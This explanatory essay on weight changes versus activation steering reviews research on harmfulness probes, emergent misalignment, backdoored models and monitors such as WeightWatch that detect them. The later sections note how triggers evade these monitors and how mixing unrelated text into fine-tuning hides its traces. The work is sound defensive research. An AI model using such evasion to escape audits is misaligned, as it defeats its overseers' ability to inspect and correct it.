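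Steering is a special case of a weight change. If one entry of the input x is always 1, a rank-one edit uvᵀ, where v is 1 at that entry and 0 elsewhere, adds u to the output for every input. In general, a weight change in one matrix is a sum of rank-one changes, each with its own input and output directions. A full task vector contains such a sum for every matrix, so calling the whole vector "harmfulness" is a claim about many directions at once.

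The same formula helps to explain why weight vectors with similar effects can have a low cosine similarity. For two rank-one changes,

cos(u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂).

Nikolich and colleagues found that agreement between LoRA runs was 0.99 for the main output directions and 0.07 for the main input directions. Two rank-one weight changes with these levels of agreement would have a cosine of only 0.07, even though their output directions are almost the same.

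In task arithmetic, ΔW is the same for every input, but the resulting change in a layer's output, ΔWx, depends on the input x. *WAQS* (2026) describes these edits as "input-independent", which is true only of ΔW. By contrast, steering along the gradient of a linear probe adds the same vector to the activations every time, because the gradient of v·x is always v. The gradient of a nonlinear probe changes with the activations, so it has to be recomputed at every step.

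### When fine-tuning acts like steering

Some fine-tuned models behave almost as if someone had added a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either the riskier or the safer of two options, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could describe its own attitude to risk. Training one layer with LoRA worked as well as training all layers.

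The LoRA update added a vector to that layer at each token. Across 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The update had rank 64, so the vectors could have spanned up to 64 dimensions, but nearly all of them lay close to a single line. For the model trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

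Steering vectors trained directly for the same tasks usually matched or beat LoRA, but like weight vectors, they can differ across training runs. In a task about identifying a hidden mathematical function, vectors trained from different seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They also had low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, the activations for the function's description minus those for its code name.

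In a backdoor task, where the model should take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger, adding a fixed vector was enough to make risk-taking depend on the trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the later layers attend to. Adding the same vector to every input can therefore have different effects on different inputs.

Other weight changes are harder to reproduce by steering. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained rank-one updates that recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from fully fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-32B on reasoning. Steering with directions taken from those updates gave inconclusive results. The steering vector often had to be more than 50 times the normal size of the activations to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to keep backtracking in its reasoning. One possible reason is that steering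 discards the reading directions, which controlled when each update acted.

### Functions that only one method can express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive when a small weight change and a small shift in activations have the same effect. They start from the gated unit found in most current language models, which computes

GLU(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

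Here h is the input, the three W's are weight matrices, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. To a first approximation, shifting the input by Δh has the same effect as changing W_g and W_u if

W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h.

Changing W_d also adds the term (ΔW_d)m, which a shift can include if it is applied after the unit but not before it.

The match is usually only approximate, even for small changes. If h has 4,096 entries and W_g and W_u have 14,336 rows each, the 4,096 numbers in one shift have to satisfy 28,672 conditions. The required shift also varies with h. Adila and colleagues therefore steer with small trained adapters whose output depends on the activations. They place the adapters at the end of each block, after the model has added the unit's output to the activations that bypassed it.

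They prove that fine-tuning and this kind of steering can express different functions. A simplified version of their example is a block that computes x + ReLU(x) for a single number x. Fine-tuning can change the weight on the ReLU term but not the x that bypasses it. Steering at the end of the block can scale the whole sum but can't scale the two terms separately.

| Target function | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 | What can produce it |
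|---|---|---|---|
| x + ReLU(x) | 2 | −1 | The original block |
| x + 2ReLU(x) | 3 | −1 | Fine-tuning |
| 2x + 2ReLU(x) | 4 | −2 | Steering |
| 2x + ReLU(x) | 3 | −2 | Only both together |

A fixed steering vector couldn't produce any of the last three, because it adds the same amount to both outputs. The proof assumes that the unit's internal features stay fixed and can't reproduce x. The limit on fine-tuning may not apply to a network with more flexible units or more layers to adjust.

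On six tests of reasoning and knowledge, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, depending on the model. Fixed vectors fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short. Rank-one adapters, which have the same form as u(v·x), beat fixed vectors in three of the four models while training only slightly more parameters. Letting the shift depend on the input seems to help, though the tests measured only accuracy, not whether the methods learned the same concept.

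Fixed vectors can still perform well. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), vectors trained with reinforcement learning matched full fine-tuning on most combinations of model and mathematics test, and where they fell short, LoRA usually matched it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that one such vector, in the last layer, mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" and "Step", a simple effect that the label "reasoning vector" would obscure.

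### What harmfulness probes detect

One clear advantage of a probe over a weight vector is that a researcher can check its score on each labelled input. But high accuracy on examples like those used to train the probe is weak evidence that it detects the intended concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in seven open models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they recognised between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in two other datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

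The probes may still have learned something about harm despite these low figures. Both test sets contain only harmful requests, so a probe with a badly placed threshold could miss all of them even if it ranked them above harmless ones. A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a confound. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that recognised 99.5% of the AdvBench prompts also labelled 79.4% of the harmless versions as harmful.

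Rewording the harmless versions to change their structure brought accuracy back to 96%. This suggests that the probe relied on phrasing, but the probes also classified many unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless, so some of the recovery may come from a tendency to classify anything new as harmless. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, with most above 95%. Good accuracy on those datasets therefore doesn't require a language model's activations.

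Olmo 3 7B allows an even stricter control. Its published checkpoints span its training, so researchers can build a harmfulness direction from a checkpoint that has learned nothing yet. They measure the direction by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the maximum. For seven kinds of harm, directions from the earliest checkpoints already scored close to 1 on prompts from the same datasets. These checkpoints had not yet learned what harm is, so the scores must come from differences in wording or structure that even an untrained network preserves.

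Rewording the Olmo test prompts lowered some early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy violations hardly fell. The untrained checkpoint scored near chance only when the harmless prompts shared the structure of the harmful ones. A high score on the original test is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents harm.

The seven directions remained distinct as training continued. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations stayed apart. The directions for hate speech and discrimination were in between. An overall harmfulness direction is an average over these kinds of harm, so its meaning depends on which kinds the dataset contains and in what proportions. The same is true of a task vector trained on a mixture of harmful answers.

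A direction that detects harm at one position in a prompt may detect something else at another. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compared requests that models had handled wrongly. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but after the formatting tokens that follow, they resembled those for requests it had accepted. Zhao and colleagues used the first position to build a detector for Qwen2, which recognised 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

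Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests leaves the activation signal for harmfulness largely intact, so a probe can still detect harmful inputs afterwards. To undo the fine-tuning, a developer needs the weight difference.

### From probes to steering

A direction that detects a concept accurately may be useless for controlling it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes for sycophancy on different parts of a model. Probes on the MLPs, the units that process each token separately, were very accurate, but steering with their directions often failed to change behaviour and sometimes did worse than steering with random vectors. Steering with directions from the attention heads worked better.

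Conversely, a direction sometimes changes a behaviour it doesn't represent. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one source of such directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can build a persona vector from a plain-language description of a trait. The vector is again a difference of averages, and researchers can use it to strengthen, suppress or monitor the trait.

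*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared ready-made vectors for critical roles with a vector built for sycophancy, using ten random vectors of the same strength as a control. As summarised in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as the sycophancy vector did, and preserved accuracy when the user was right. Their directions were largely unrelated to the sycophancy direction, so reducing sycophancy is not enough to show that a vector represents it.

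*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* recommends checking that a probe can detect a behaviour before trying to steer it. It reports no usable linear direction for giving in under pressure from the user.

Steering also affected Olmo more in one direction than the other. The unmodified model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Steering it towards harmfulness raised refusals to a very high rate, but steering it away from harmfulness lowered them only modestly. Steering with directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the output incoherent, even though those directions had scored very well as probes.

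| | Weight difference | Probe | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Behaviour of the edited model | Accuracy on labelled inputs | Behaviour of the steered model |
| Typical confound | Anything else the training changed | Anything else that separates the two sets of examples | The same, plus a general preference for certain words |
| Reach | Models with the same architecture and, in practice, a shared checkpoint | Models whose activations encode the concept in the same way | The same as a probe |
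| Cost to make | One or two training runs | Labelled examples and their activations | The same as a probe, or a small training run |
| Cost in use | None after the edit | One small calculation per reading | Access to activations while the model runs |

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used published work to rate steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They judge that steering vectors made by subtraction are specific, need little compute and are easy to reverse, with mixed evidence on whether they generalise. They rate LoRA higher on generalisation but find mixed evidence on its specificity. They consider full fine-tuning reliable on its target task, but it takes a lot of compute and is prone to unintended changes. They note that few experiments compare steering directly with fine-tuning, so these ratings partly reflect differences in how researchers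 tested each method.

### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf made one of the closest comparisons between activations and weights by trying to block emergent misalignment in both. He first had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful. Since only the description differed, it caused the change in activations. He took the four main directions of this change in each of four domains, including code, and combined what they shared into a "persona subspace".

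The persona subspaces for different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so overlap across domains is not enough to identify a persona. Better evidence for a persona is that the persona subspace mostly lay outside the style subspace, with an overlap of 0.18.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at three layers.

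| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% |
| Comparison run for the weight experiment | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% |

Removing the subspace from the activations prevented misalignment, while removing it from the weight gradient had almost no effect. Removing it from the gradient kept the matrices that write to the activations from changing along the subspace, but the model could still use it.

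For example, suppose a layer already writes the persona direction s whenever its input contains a feature p. Fine-tuning could change an earlier layer to write more of p. The gradient filter allows this change because it is not along s, but the later layer then writes more of s. Removing s from the activations would block both this indirect route and any direct one.

Another difference is that the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the weight runs only two, so each experiment needs its own comparison. In a further run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona subspace. The model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, so writing along the subspace can contribute to misalignment even though blocking it doesn't prevent misalignment.

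The successful intervention had a serious drawback, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Both results came from the same judge's alignment ratings, so anything that generally improved the model's answers would lower both scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to act as a bad adviser. The random subspace was also a limited control. It had the same rank as the persona subspace, but the model didn't normally use the two to the same extent. All these results come from one model of one size.

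The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the subspace only after training, while the model generated answers, cut misalignment by 36%. Adding it to the original model raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4% at the highest strength that still left most answers coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Adding the subspace is therefore a powerful way to cause misalignment, but the fine-tuned model probably also has other ways to produce it.

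Editing the weights after training did not help. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it left the misalignment in place. In another test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the activations and then injected misalignment through the activations. The edited model responded at the same injection strength as the unedited one. When he extracted the persona direction again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had removed from those matrices.

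These edits used a direction found in activations to decide what to change in the weights. Nadaf had somewhat more success with directions taken from the weight changes of three published misaligned models. Preventing a new fine-tuning run from changing weights along these directions lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random constraint. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad adviser when asked to. A direction that is useful in either activations or weights may therefore need a different counterpart in the other.

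### Monitoring a model through its weights

A probe for a backdoor needs examples that contain the trigger, but a weight difference exists even if nobody knows the trigger. Weight differences are therefore useful, in principle, for inspecting a model from an untrusted source. The most direct method would be to measure how far a weight change points towards misalignment. Nadaf's misalignment gradient failed at this, because a first training step on harmless chat scored higher than the three misaligned models.

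The same three models looked much more alike in their activations. After Nadaf removed the component along one general direction, the models' activation shifts agreed at 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are a weak control for a monitor, though, because harmless training on advice might produce some of the same shift.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid assuming what a weight change should look like. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights and splits the difference in each matrix into rank-one parts,

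ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

ordered by their size σᵢ. It keeps the 20 largest writing directions uᵢ from each of two matrices per layer. While the model runs, it records the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction, and flags any input that falls outside the range seen so far.

This method needs no labelled examples, but it needs a lot of ordinary traffic. If n inputs come from the same source in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. The false alarm rate across t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the upper bound is about 25.6% after 10,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million.

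In eight of nine types of backdoored model, the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, flagging 36% to 95% of responses about the forgotten material.

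WeightWatch finds its directions without a triggering input, but it can't raise an alarm until it processes one. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the method to audit a model in advance, they examined the conversations that produced the most extreme values. They note that this can't reveal a backdoor if none of those conversations contains the trigger. An alarm means only that an input strongly activates something that fine-tuning changed, and that change may be harmless.

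The audits revealed real habits. Several of Qwen 2.5's directions involved emoji, and the model used them in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the number of directions about a topic was a poor guide to how common that topic was in the training data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, yet none of the model's directions had a political label. The labels came from GPT-5.1's summaries of the most extreme conversations, so even here the meaning of a weight direction came from the inputs that activated it.

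Another approach is to measure how a weight change affects activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their base models on random web pages and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Converting the average into words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

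For a single rank-one change, the average difference is u(v·x̄), where x̄ is the average activation on the unrelated text. The method can therefore detect a change that acts on almost any input, but not one whose reading direction v responds only to a rare trigger. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, presumably because the model then had to learn when the new behaviour applied. Training a model this way, deliberately or not, would make it much harder to audit with this method.

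In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight change. They created 4,760 LoRA updates that each made a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. When the prompt did not contain the code, Qwen3-4B's descriptions of the hidden topics scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter, compared with 1.21 when the researchers just asked the model what it had learned.

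The adapter did not generalise to other kinds of weight change. The version trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on updates that taught a model about news stories, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret codes identified none of the 100 test codes in any of five models. The researchers also don't know whether the adapter reads the weight change itself or the activations it produces, since the fine-tuned model has to run to produce an answer.
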